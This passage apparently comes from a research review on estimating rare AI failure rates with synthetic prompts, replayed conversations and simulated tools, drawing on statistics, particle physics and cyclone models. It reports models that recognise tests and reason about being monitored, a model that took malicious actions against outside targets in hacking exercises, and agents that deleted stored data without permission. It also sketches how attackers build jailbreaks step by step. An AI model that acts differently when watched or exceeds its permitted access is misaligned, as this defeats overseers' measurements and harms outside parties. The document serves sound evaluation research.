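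Synthetic prompts may be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 Thinking look for any misaligned behaviour in answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared the ranking this produced with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations. For the 11 models in both, the rankings had a correlation of 0.97. One explanation they offer is that both methods mainly measure common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, even though Petri targets rarer and more serious ones. If so, the agreement is not evidence that either method can rank models by rare harm.

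### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results. Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.2 showed this awareness in real conversations, replayed conversations and conventional tests.

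| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

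The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic largely involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The figure of nearly 100% doesn't apply directly to learned generators, because the conventional tests included public benchmarks and staged scenarios, not prompts from a generator trained to write like users. But prompts from one generator with one set of instructions often share a style, and a model might learn to recognise it. A tester can check for this by mixing generated prompts with real ones and asking the target model which are tests. If it flags 5% of the real prompts and 60% of the generated ones, the measured rate of harm may be too low. Similar shares wouldn't prove that the generated prompts are representative, because they could still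 cover the wrong subjects.

Replaying real prompts may not always keep a model from recognizing a test. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several other models had produced the original traffic, so Astra may be more suspicious in general. It may also have noticed flaws in the simulation, particularly in the tools.

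### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This second model is also a learned input generator, but it generates tool responses instead of user messages.

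They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could draw on four sources:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
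- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four sources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference. The team had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator's instructions and the judge's, so the score shows that the simulation could fool this particular judge. In the later replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated version about 42% of the time.

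A high realism score doesn't guarantee accurate rates, because a rare failure may depend on one unusual tool response that the simulator seldom produces. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. Comparing the rates in replay with those in real use is a better check. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, most kinds of misbehaviour were about as common as in real use. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol forecast an increase in serious misbehaviour over GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model.

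Simulating the user as well would allow longer tests. OpenAI uses conversations with simulated users as deliberately difficult tests of how models handle subjects such as self-harm, not as a way to estimate rates, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This caution is reasonable, because the results in *Lost in Simulation* depended on which model played the customer.

### Failures too rare to replay

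Deployment Simulation still samples directly, so it needs a large sample to detect rare behaviour. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. GPT-5.4's real rates in the 20 categories ranged from about 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 310, so the blind forecasts of those rates don't test the method's accuracy for rarer behaviour.

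Replaying real conversations gives limited evidence about very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. In the coding replay of Astra, which covered 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's answers for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It flagged neither model at the highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the absence of flags at that level is compatible with a true rate of up to 1 in 18,000.

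For rarer failures, they suggest stratified sampling, which means replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards. The developer sorts past conversations into groups and estimates the overall rate as

$$\hat r=\sum_s W_s\,\frac{k_s}{n_s},$$

where $W_s$ is the share of real traffic in group $s$, $n_s$ is the number of conversations replayed from it, and $k_s$ is the number of failures among them. This is a simple form of the reweighting used with directed generators, but the developer can count the shares $W_s$ in real traffic instead of having to guess how often users would send each prompt.

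Suppose a company has 100 million stored conversations, and a new model would fail on ten of them. A classifier flags 1% of the conversations as risky, including nine of the ten failures. Replaying all million risky conversations would reveal about nine failures, whereas replaying a million at random would probably reveal none. But if the company also replays 100,000 of the other conversations and finds no failures, their failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the true overall rate. Stratified sampling therefore works well only if the classifier flags the dangerous conversations, including those that are dangerous only for the new model.

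Reweighting old traffic won't help if the dangerous situation never appears in it, which may happen when a new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access. Astra often reasoned that the setting might be simulated, so its behaviour in a real one could differ. Replaying employees' ordinary coding tasks would rarely, if ever, put a model in that situation, so the low rate of serious flags in that replay is no evidence about what the model would do there.

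## Why more synthetic inputs do not add real evidence

Generating more synthetic prompts does not add real evidence about failures that are too rare for the log of user conversations to contain. A developer who replays the log has only as many conversations as users have sent. A generator can write new prompts indefinitely, but it is trained on those same conversations.

Suppose a company has a log of 10,000 real prompts. Users send one dangerous kind of prompt once in every 50,000. It always makes the new model cause harm, and no other prompt does. The chance that the log contains none of these prompts is

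$$\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.2}\approx 82\%.$$

If the log contains no prompts that cause the failure, a generator trained only on the log may never write one. The company could then run ten million synthetic tests without a failure and, using the $3/n$ bound, report a rate of at most 3 in 10 million. The true rate is about 67 times that bound. Testing the model on the 10,000 real prompts would have given a correct but much looser bound of 3 in 10,000.

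The synthetic estimate is also wrong when the log does contain the dangerous kind. The table assumes that the generator copies the log's proportions exactly.

| Dangerous prompts in the log | Chance | Result of ten million synthetic tests | Compared with the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | No failures, so a bound of 3 in 10 million | Bound 67 times too low |
| One | 16% | About 1 in 10,000 | 5 times too high |
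| Two | 1.6% | About 1 in 5,000 | 10 times too high |

If the log contained one dangerous prompt, the tests would produce about 1,000 failures. The usual formula would give an error of about 3%, even though the estimate would be five times the true rate.

### The three parts of the error

Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, split this kind of error into three parts. Let $\theta_0$ be the true value, $Q$ the distribution that the trained generator samples from, and $\hat\theta$ the estimate from $N_s$ synthetic samples. $Q$ is itself partly a matter of chance, because different training data or a different training run would have produced a different generator. The expected squared error is

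$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta\mid Q)\big]}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_Q\big[\mathrm{E}(\hat\theta\mid Q)\big]}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathrm{E}[\hat\theta]-\theta_0\big)^2}_{\text{bias}}.$$

The sampling part is the variation between batches from the same generator, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N_s$. The training part is the variation between generators trained on different data or from different random starts. The bias is the error that would remain after averaging over all those generators. Producing more synthetic samples reduces only the sampling part.

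In the example, a generator that copies the log's proportions has no bias. With ten million synthetic prompts, the typical error from sampling is 7% of the true rate. The typical error from training the generator is 2.2 times the true rate, and it would be just as large with ten billion prompts.

Bias, unlike the sampling and training parts of the error, can be large even when all the estimates agree. Suppose every generator refuses to write the dangerous kind of prompt, even when the log contains it. Every batch from every generator would then give an estimate of zero. The sampling and training parts would both be zero, but the bias would equal the entire true rate.

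Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much synthetic samples can reveal. A trained generator takes no further measurements of the system it imitates, and they compare sampling from it to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no detail. In statistical terms, the synthetic samples can't contain more Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown value, than the training data. If $N_r$ is the number of real samples and $\mathcal I$ the information in each, any unbiased estimate satisfies

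$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\ge\frac{1}{N_r\,\mathcal I},$$

however many synthetic samples go into it. For a failure rate $p$, the right-hand side is $p(1-p)/N_r$, which is the ordinary error from counting failures among the real prompts. An estimate can beat this limit only by accepting some bias.

### Where the error levels off

Huang and colleagues found that a small bias can be worth accepting. They simulated a molecule in a liquid and recorded how the energy gap between two of its electronic states changed over time. They trained four kinds of generator on 0.1 nanoseconds of this record (100,000 points) and compared the results with 10 nanoseconds of real simulation.

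The best generator was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic sequence step by step. As the team added synthetic data, the errors in the estimated correlations and frequency spectrum fell, then levelled off once there were about 4 nanoseconds of synthetic data. The estimates were then as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation. Generating 40 times as much synthetic data as training data therefore gave the same accuracy as 2.5 to 5 times as much real data. When the team added more real data instead, the errors kept falling.

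The improvement came from the diffusion model smoothing out some of the chance fluctuations in its training data, which reduced variance by more than it increased bias. But the team measured correlations and spectra, which are averages over the whole record. They warn that using the generator to study rare events would require the tail of its distribution to be accurate.

Two of the other generators had a much larger bias. The team trained them to predict the next value as a single number, so they learned its average and produced sequences that varied too little. A longer synthetic record would have had the same fault. Language models normally avoid this particular problem because they pick their words partly at random.

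### The dispute in particle physics

Particle physicists have argued since 2020 about whether synthetic data can be worth more than the data used to train the generator. Their standard collision simulations are slow, but a generator trained on a limited number of simulated collisions can quickly produce more.

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020) argued in *GANplifying Event Samples* that a gain is possible because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions. A smooth curve through scattered points fills the gaps between them and averages out chance clusters. If the true distribution is also smooth, the curve can be closer to it than the points are.

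They tested this with 100 points drawn from a distribution with two peaks. Their generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real data. They divided the range into 10, 20 or 50 intervals that should each contain an equal share of the points, then measured how far the actual shares were from equal. By this measure, 10,000 generated points were as accurate as 150 to 500 real ones, depending on the number of intervals.

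The gain also levelled off in a similar example in *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022). The first 100 generated points were as informative as 100 real ones, but the next 900 together added only as much information as another 100 real points. Some reported gains are larger. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) cites a study of simulated particle showers in which the output of a generator trained on 1,000 showers performed about as well as up to 50,000 showers from the standard simulator.

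Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2020), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, disputed the gain. They pointed out that anyone with the training data can train a generator as part of the analysis. Anything that can be learned from the synthetic data can therefore be learned from the training data, so adding synthetic data can't improve on the best possible analysis of the training data.

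Suppose a set of simulated collisions fits two values for the mass of the top quark, 173 and 175 GeV, about equally well. A generator trained on that set will reproduce the ambiguity in every batch, so a million more generated collisions won't settle which mass is right. Matchev and colleagues answer the smoothness argument in the same way, arguing that many smooth curves fit the same points and the generator isn't guaranteed to produce the true one.

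They accept that synthetic data could improve an analysis that wastes information. In their deliberately artificial example, an analysis randomly discards half of its data, and a generator trained on all the data could make up for the loss.

#### How both sides can be right

Two simple examples from the dispute show how the gain depends on the analysis. In the example from Matchev and colleagues, a tester draws 100 points from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, fits a bell curve to them, and estimates the mean from new points sampled from the fit. The typical error never falls below 0.1, the error from the original 100 points.

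Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, also fit a bell curve, but estimate the share of points between 0 and 0.5. They assume the width is known and fit only the mean. With 1,000 training points, the generated sample gives an estimate as accurate as counting how many of 70,000 real points fall in that range.

The two cases differ because averaging the points already makes full use of the data when estimating the mean, while counting the points in a range ignores their exact positions. The fitted curve uses those positions and the knowledge that the distribution is a bell curve of a certain width. A tester could calculate the share from the fitted curve without generating any points. The 70-fold gain therefore comes from knowing the shape, and the synthetic points are only a way of using that knowledge.

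Bahl and colleagues agree that a gain requires assumptions beyond the data, and they found a gain in a realistic test. They trained three kinds of generator on about 500,000 simulated collisions that produced pairs of top quarks. In a high-energy range containing about 8 in 10,000 collisions, samples from the best generator were as informative as nearly twice the training data. They confirmed this with about 8 million further simulated collisions. The best generator had some of the symmetries of relativity built in, and a standard transformer without them showed no gain.

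The result also depended on the measure. With a stricter test that could detect any difference across the full range of collisions, even the best generator's output was worth no more than a tenth of its training data. These results show that a gain is possible for some quantities in some regions, but a tester cannot assume that it applies to the quantity they care about.

### Why the gain may not reach the rarest inputs

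Butter and colleagues saw the largest improvement where training points were plentiful. Even with 50 intervals, each outermost interval in their first test contained 2% of the distribution, so the test provides little evidence about events as rare as 1 in 50,000. Bahl and colleagues tested a ring-shaped distribution and looked separately at the outermost 5% of points, where the synthetic sample was less informative than the training data in two dimensions and almost uninformative in four.

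A generator can do well on fairly rare events, as the high-energy collisions show, but about 400 of the 500,000 training examples would have fallen in that range. The log of 10,000 prompts contains on average only 0.2 dangerous prompts, so the generator usually has no dangerous examples to smooth.

A generator can assign a probability to a region with no training examples, but that probability depends on the shape it learned from other regions. Suppose 999 in 1,000 points come from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest come from one with the same center that is three times as wide. A sample of 1,000 points would contain about one from the wider curve, and it would probably look ordinary. A tester who assumed only the narrower curve would estimate the share of points between 0 and 0.5 to within 0.1%, but would underestimate the share above 4 by a factor of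 about four and the share above 5 by a factor of about 170.

Smoothness is also harder to justify for prompts than for particle collisions. *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that, for the calculations it studies, physicists know the distribution has no features narrower than certain peaks of known width. There is no comparable theory of text, and Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can change a model's probability of causing harm by several orders of magnitude.

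### When a generator brings in outside knowledge

A generator can contain more information than the log if some of that information came from elsewhere. Matchev and colleagues accept that training on outside data can overcome the limits of a small sample. Most prompt generators are language models trained on a huge amount of other text, which may include examples or descriptions of dangerous prompts. An expert can also tell the generator what to write, as Jones and colleagues did when they asked for prompts about particular chemical and biological agents.

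In the example, such a generator might produce the dangerous prompt even though the log doesn't contain it. The company could then find a fault it would otherwise miss, but it still wouldn't know how often users send the prompt.

The company can combine the two sources of evidence. Since the log of 10,000 prompts contains no examples, users probably send this kind of prompt at most 3 times in 10,000. The company can then have the generator write 100,000 prompts of this kind and measure how the model responds:

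- If the model causes harm 60% of the time, this kind of prompt causes harm at most 1.8 times in 10,000 uses.
- If it causes harm 0.1% of the time, the limit is 3 in 10 million.

The second limit equals the false bound from the first example, but here the company has evidence for it. The company used synthetic tests to measure the model's response and the real log to bound how often the situation arises. The limit covers only this kind of prompt, and it assumes that the generated versions are as likely to cause harm as the ones users write.

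A generator can produce realistic prompts without having learned anything new. *Sample Amplification* (2019) distinguishes enlarging a dataset so that it passes as real from learning the distribution behind it. The first can be possible when the second is not, because someone who sees only the enlarged dataset can't tell which items are new. The paper concludes that evaluating a generator properly requires close inspection of its training data. For a prompt generator, this means checking which kinds of dangerous prompt came from the log and which came from pretraining or instructions.

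### Intervals that include the generator

An interval based only on the number of synthetic tests leaves out the error from training the generator. A tester can estimate that error by training several generators and comparing their results. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, explain that changing only the random start measures only the variation it causes. To include the effect of limited data, the tester must also change the training set. Huang and colleagues' range of 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds leaves out this effect because it came from four generators trained on the same data.

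The usual way to vary the training set is the bootstrap:

1. Draw 10,000 prompts at random from the log, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train a new generator on this set, with a new random start.
3. Generate prompts, test the target model on them, and record the failure rate.
4. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

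Suppose the log contains one dangerous prompt and the generators copy the proportions in their training sets. The dangerous prompt will be missing from about 37% of the new training sets, appear once in another 37%, and appear at least twice in the rest. The 95% interval runs from zero to about 3 in 10,000, which includes the true rate of 1 in 50,000. An interval based only on the ten million synthetic tests would run from about 0.94 to 1.06 in 10,000 and exclude the true rate.

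The same results show how many real prompts the synthetic ones are worth. Bahl and colleagues take the variance between generators and subtract the part due to sampling, which leaves $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$. If $\bar p$ is the average failure rate, the equivalent number of real samples is

$$n_{\text{equiv}}=\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is 0.0001 and $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is about $10^{-8}$, so $n_{\text{equiv}}$ is about 10,000. The ten million synthetic prompts therefore provide no more evidence than the original log. Bahl and colleagues warn that this calculation can overestimate the gain when there is little training data. In their four-dimensional ring test, it gave a gain of 2.8 when the true gain was about 1.3.

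The bootstrap fails completely when the log contains no dangerous prompts, because every resampled set also contains none. All the generators may then give an estimated rate of zero. Their estimates can also agree because the generators share a bias, such as a refusal to write certain requests. Diefenbacher and colleagues note that a generator has no built-in check for what it is missing.

A tester should therefore also calculate the upper limit on the total failure rate from the real prompts, and report a lower figure only if outside evidence justifies it. In the example, the limit stays at 3 in 10,000 until the company tests more real prompts or learns something else about what users send.

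## Why learned generators produce too few extreme inputs

A generator can produce too few examples of a dangerous kind of input even when its training data contained some. Numerical generators, which produce things like vehicle speeds or wind fields, face a mathematical limit on how often they can produce extreme values. Language models don't have that limit, but how people train and sample from them can have a similar effect.

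### The limit on numerical generators

Most numerical generators draw random noise from a bell curve and use a neural network $g$ to turn it into realistic output. Standard networks are Lipschitz, meaning that if the noise changes by some amount, the output changes by at most $L$ times that amount, for some fixed $L$.

Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a function of this kind can't turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed output. They call a variable $X$ heavy-tailed if the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ is infinite for every $\lambda>0$. For a single noise value $Z$ from a standard bell curve, the proof takes two steps. Limited steepness means that $g(Z)\le g(0)+L|Z|$, so the output can exceed $x$ only if $|Z|$ exceeds $(x-g(0))/L$. Therefore, for $x$ above $g(0)$,

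$$\Pr[g(Z)>x]\;\le\;\Pr\!\left[|Z|>\frac{x-g(0)}{L}\right]\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-g(0))^2}{2L^2}\right).$$

The right-hand side falls as fast as a bell curve, whatever the network learned. Training can stretch the curve by raising $L$, but can't change its type. For other light-tailed noise, the same inequality shows that the average of $e^{\lambda g(Z)}$ is at most $e^{\lambda g(0)}$ times the average of $e^{\lambda L|Z|}$, which is finite for small enough $\lambda$. *Copula & Marginal Flows* proved a similar result in 2019 as its main theorem, which limits a generator's tails to those of a stretched and shifted version of its noise.

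A normal distribution can have the same variance as a heavy-tailed one and still produce far fewer extreme values. A million draws from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy-tailed data, would contain about 1,060 values above 10. A million draws from a normal distribution with the same variance would almost certainly contain none, because each draw has only about a 4 in a billion chance of exceeding 10.

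A function that turns standard normal noise into this t distribution has to keep getting steeper away from the centre. Its slope is about 1.1 at the centre, 11 where the output is 10, and 160 where the output is 100. A network can learn the part of this curve that its training data covers. Suppose it is trained on 10,000 values and fits the true function perfectly up to 22, a level that about one of those values will exceed. If it continues in a straight line from there, it will produce values above 100 about 11,000 times less often than it should.

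Many common networks extrapolate in a straight line. Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Pareto GAN* that a network built from piecewise linear parts eventually behaves linearly in every direction, so it can fit the training data closely and still extrapolate badly. When they trained a generator on heavy-tailed data using noise from a bounded range, every value it produced lay between −15 and 15. Jaini and colleagues saw the same problem in Real-NVP, a popular generator. On a scale where larger numbers mean heavier tails, the data scored 0.81, while the noise and the trained generator both scored 0.15.

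*On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Oriol, 2021) shows that this limit holds even though neural networks are often described as able to approximate any function. The approximation guarantee covers only a bounded region, and the shape of a tail depends on what happens outside every bounded region.

Limited steepness also makes it hard to produce a rare group that is separate from the rest. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) derives a minimum steepness for matching such data exactly. In one dimension, suppose the rare group makes up 1 in 50,000 inputs, and the generator's noise must change by a tenth of a standard deviation for its output to cross the gap. The generator then produces about one meaningless in-between value for every two members of the rare group. Training that penalises in-between values may therefore favour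 a generator that never produces the rare group.

### What training rewards

Engelke and colleagues add that training losses mostly measure how well a model fits common cases. A language model's loss is the average negative log-probability it assigns to its training examples, so a mistake about a rare kind of input affects the loss only in proportion to how often that kind appears.

Suppose 1 in 50,000 prompts is of a dangerous kind, and the generator produces that kind a tenth as often as it should. This adds about 0.000028 to the average loss. The loss would rise by the same amount if the generator produced a common kind of prompt 50.4% of the time instead of 50%. That second error hardly matters to a tester, but the first could make the estimated rate of harm a tenth of its true value.

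The loss gives some protection because it becomes very large if the generator gives almost no probability to a training example. A developer can also give rare examples more weight. Neither helps with a kind of input that never appeared in the training data, because the loss is lowest when the generator gives that kind no probability.

### How language models narrow what they write

A language model gives every possible token some probability at each step, so in principle it could write any prompt. In practice, several things make unusual prompts much rarer or impossible.

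The most direct cause is truncated sampling. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of, say, 95%. This prevents the occasional nonsensical word, but it also excludes more prompts as their length grows. If the discarded tokens have an average combined probability of 3% at each step, about 78% of the 50-token prompts that the full model would write contain at least one discarded token ($1-0.97^{50}$), so the truncated generator can't produce them. Most of these prompts are unremarkable, but a jailbreak that depends on odd spelling or a strange sequence of symbols is especially likely to be excluded.

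Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, makes unusual tokens rarer without removing them. A token that is 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token at a temperature of 1 becomes about 19,000 times less likely at 0.7. Reweighting can correct for a lower temperature, but not for truncation.

Turning off truncation won't necessarily make the generator produce new themes. When a tester repeats one instruction 100,000 times, the generator may return to the same few themes with different wording. If the 100,000 prompts fall into 50 equal themes, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a theme, Kaur's correction for clustered prompts implies that they give an estimate only about as precise as 500 independent prompts would. A million prompts on the same 50 themes would also be equivalent to about 500.

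A tester can check for this by grouping prompts by meaning and counting the groups, but the count for generated prompts is hard to interpret without one for real prompts. Suppose 300 of 10,000 real prompts are each the only one in their group. The standard Good–Turing estimate is then that about 3% of future user prompts will belong to groups missing from the sample. The same calculation on generated prompts estimates only how often the generator's future prompts will belong to new groups. If the generator keeps repeating the same 50 themes, the estimate will be almost zero, and the generator will appear to have covered everything.

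Refusals remove the prompts that matter most, because safety training teaches a model not to help with attacks, and writing a realistic attack can look like helping. Jones and colleagues avoided this by using a version of Claude without the usual refusals. With an ordinary model, the tester may not notice the problem, because the model can write a milder prompt instead of refusing openly. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up 1 in 50,000 real prompts and the model avoids writing it nine times out of ten, only about 1 in 55,000 prompts will be missing. That is probably too few for a general comparison with real prompts to detect.

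### Attackers who adapt and uses that don't exist yet

Even a generator that reproduced past prompts perfectly would miss some future ones. Attackers choose each prompt after seeing how the model responded to the last one, so their prompts depend on the model under test, and no sample collected before that model existed can fully represent them.

Suppose a jailbreak works only if a prompt has three features, each of which appears in 1 in 37 ordinary prompts. If the features are independent, about 1 in 50,000 prompts will have all three, so someone sending random prompts would need about 50,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell when one feature weakens the model's resistance can keep it and look for the next, and would need only about 111 attempts.

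The attacker might then publish the jailbreak. If its share of traffic rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, it will cause 100 times as much harm, although the model hasn't changed. When the developer blocks it, attackers will look for another. A generator trained on old logs therefore learns the attacks people tried against earlier models, some of which may be common in the logs only because they worked then.

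A generator trained by trial and error against the new model comes closer to imitating an attacker, but it finds only the attacks its methods can reach.

New uses cause a similar problem even when nobody means harm. When a model gains the ability to run a company's accounts or operate a web browser for hours, people will send it tasks they never gave its predecessor. Developers can measure ordinary week-to-week drift in traffic, but a new ability can change the mix of prompts suddenly. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't cover this, because it assumes future prompts will come from the same mix as past ones.

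A language model's wider reading may still let it write such prompts, but only if the tester thinks of asking for them.

### A direct test with tropical cyclones

Nobody knows everything in a large language model's training data, so it is hard to test whether a generator can produce extremes that were absent from its training. Weather researchers can control the training data more closely. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest storms from a model's training data and then tested it on forecasting storms of that kind.

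The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts it six hours later. It can forecast several days ahead when each prediction is fed back in. They made five training sets from data covering 1979 to 2015 and trained 25 networks, five on each set from different random starts. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, where lower means stronger. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that had reached Category 5, the strongest class, and whose central pressure had fallen below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

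| What the team removed from training | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, keeping all the strong storms | About the same |
| All data with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Category 3 to 5), also a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Such data from the Western Pacific only | Many Western Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
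| Such data from the North Atlantic only | Many North Atlantic storms fell well below 970 hPa |

The comparison with random removal shows that the networks failed because they lost the strong storms, not because they had less data. When forecasts started after a storm had already passed 988 hPa, the networks trained without any strong tropical storms predicted that it would weaken. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

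Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others. Their training data also included equally low pressures outside the tropics, but those storms form in a different way and did not help. Adding strong storms from another ocean improved the forecasts, because those storms work in the same way. Even so, when Western Pacific storms were removed from training, the forecasts matched the full model's for only 3 of the 13 storms there.

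#### What this implies for generators

FourCastNet is a forecasting model that gives one answer for each starting state, while a generator draws random samples. Models trained to keep the average error low tend to predict moderate values, which leads them to underestimate extremes. A generator might not underestimate extremes for this reason. The test also covered only one model and one kind of weather.

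In another way, the forecasting task was easier, because some forecasts began with a strong storm already in place and the network only had to keep it going. A generator would have to create the storm from nothing and also get its frequency right. Sun and colleagues expect the problem to affect climate emulators, which generate long artificial weather records, though they present this as speculation that needs testing. If they are right, a 10,000-year record from an emulator trained on 40 years of weather may contain little reliable information about storms stronger than any in those 40 years.

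The experiment is at most weak evidence about prompts. A new jailbreak may be a new combination of familiar tricks, which is more like a strong storm in a different ocean than a storm stronger than any seen before. In that case, a generator that had learned the trick on one subject might apply it to another. Testers could run a similar experiment by removing every example of one type of jailbreak from a generator's training data and counting how often the generator still produces that type.

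Newer weather models are better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three probabilistic models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, on 178 real storms. The two in operational use beat a leading conventional forecasting system by a larger relative margin near cyclones than worldwide. This is a good reason not to assume that AI models are always poor at extremes. But the study used existing models without removing strong storms from their training data, so it doesn't test extrapolation in the same way.

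A directed search can also produce extremes that nobody has observed. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to its starting conditions, adjusting them until a weather model sent the storm west towards the US coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The simulated storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar outcomes for four other hurricanes. The method can give planners a plausible disaster to prepare for, but it doesn't estimate how often such a storm would occur. It also relies on the weather model being right about conditions outside the record.

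### Giving a generator heavier tails

*Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes two ways around the limit on numerical generators: starting with heavier-tailed noise, or using a function whose slope can grow indefinitely.

Huster and colleagues took the first approach. They estimated how heavy the tail of the data was and drew the network's input noise from a generalized Pareto distribution with the same shape parameter. The network then keeps that shape in its output, as long as the output is unbounded. Training also needs a different measure of error, because the usual distances between real and generated data can be infinite when the tails are very heavy.

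The second approach can be as simple as taking logarithms. In *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, Pachebat (2026) replaced each heavy-tailed value $x$ with $\log(1+|x|)$, keeping its sign, and trained an ordinary generator on the results. Pachebat then reversed the transformation on the generator's outputs, which supplies the steepness that the network lacks.

In tests on artificial data with 10 to 100 variables, this method's estimates of the average of the worst 1% of values were off by 20% to 27%, compared with 42% to 88% for three earlier methods. It was also more stable. With the heaviest tails tested, it had a large error in 2% to 14% of runs, compared with 8% to 59% for a method using heavy-tailed noise and 32% to 58% for two methods that reshape the network's output.

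Taking logarithms may still leave the furthest part of the tail too thin. Huster and colleagues had shown that exponentiating the output of a network fed with normal noise produces lognormal tails, which eventually fall faster than the tail of a t distribution. In the earlier example, a network that fitted the logarithms perfectly for values up to 22 and then continued in a straight line would produce values above 100 about half as often as it should, instead of 11,000 times too rarely. It would produce values above 1,000 about 100 times too rarely. Pachebat's tests of extreme quantiles went as far as the worst 1 in 1,000. Each training set had 10,000 examples, so about ten would already have been beyond that point.

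#### Tails fitted by extreme value theory

Engelke and colleagues describe methods that fit a generalized Pareto or similar distribution to the largest values of each variable. A generator learns how the variables vary together, and the fitted distributions set how large each one can become. The generator can therefore produce values beyond the range of its training data, although these values depend on the shape of the fitted distributions.

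Even if a generator gives each variable the right tail, it may still get the dependence between extremes wrong. Suppose a car is in danger of crashing only when the road is very slippery and the vehicle behind is very close, and each happens in 1 in 1,000 runs. The two coincide in 1 in a million runs if they are independent, but in 1 in 1,000 if they always happen together. A generator could therefore reproduce each variable's distribution perfectly and still misestimate the crash rate by a factor of 1,000.

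Data from ordinary runs may not show whether variables become extreme together, because two variables can be closely related in normal conditions and unrelated in extreme ones, or the reverse. The review cites work showing that generators with a common type of network produce joint extremes in only a limited number of combinations. Some newer methods therefore model how extreme an event is separately from which variables are involved. One widely used version assumes that the variables tend to become extreme together and gives little information when they don't.

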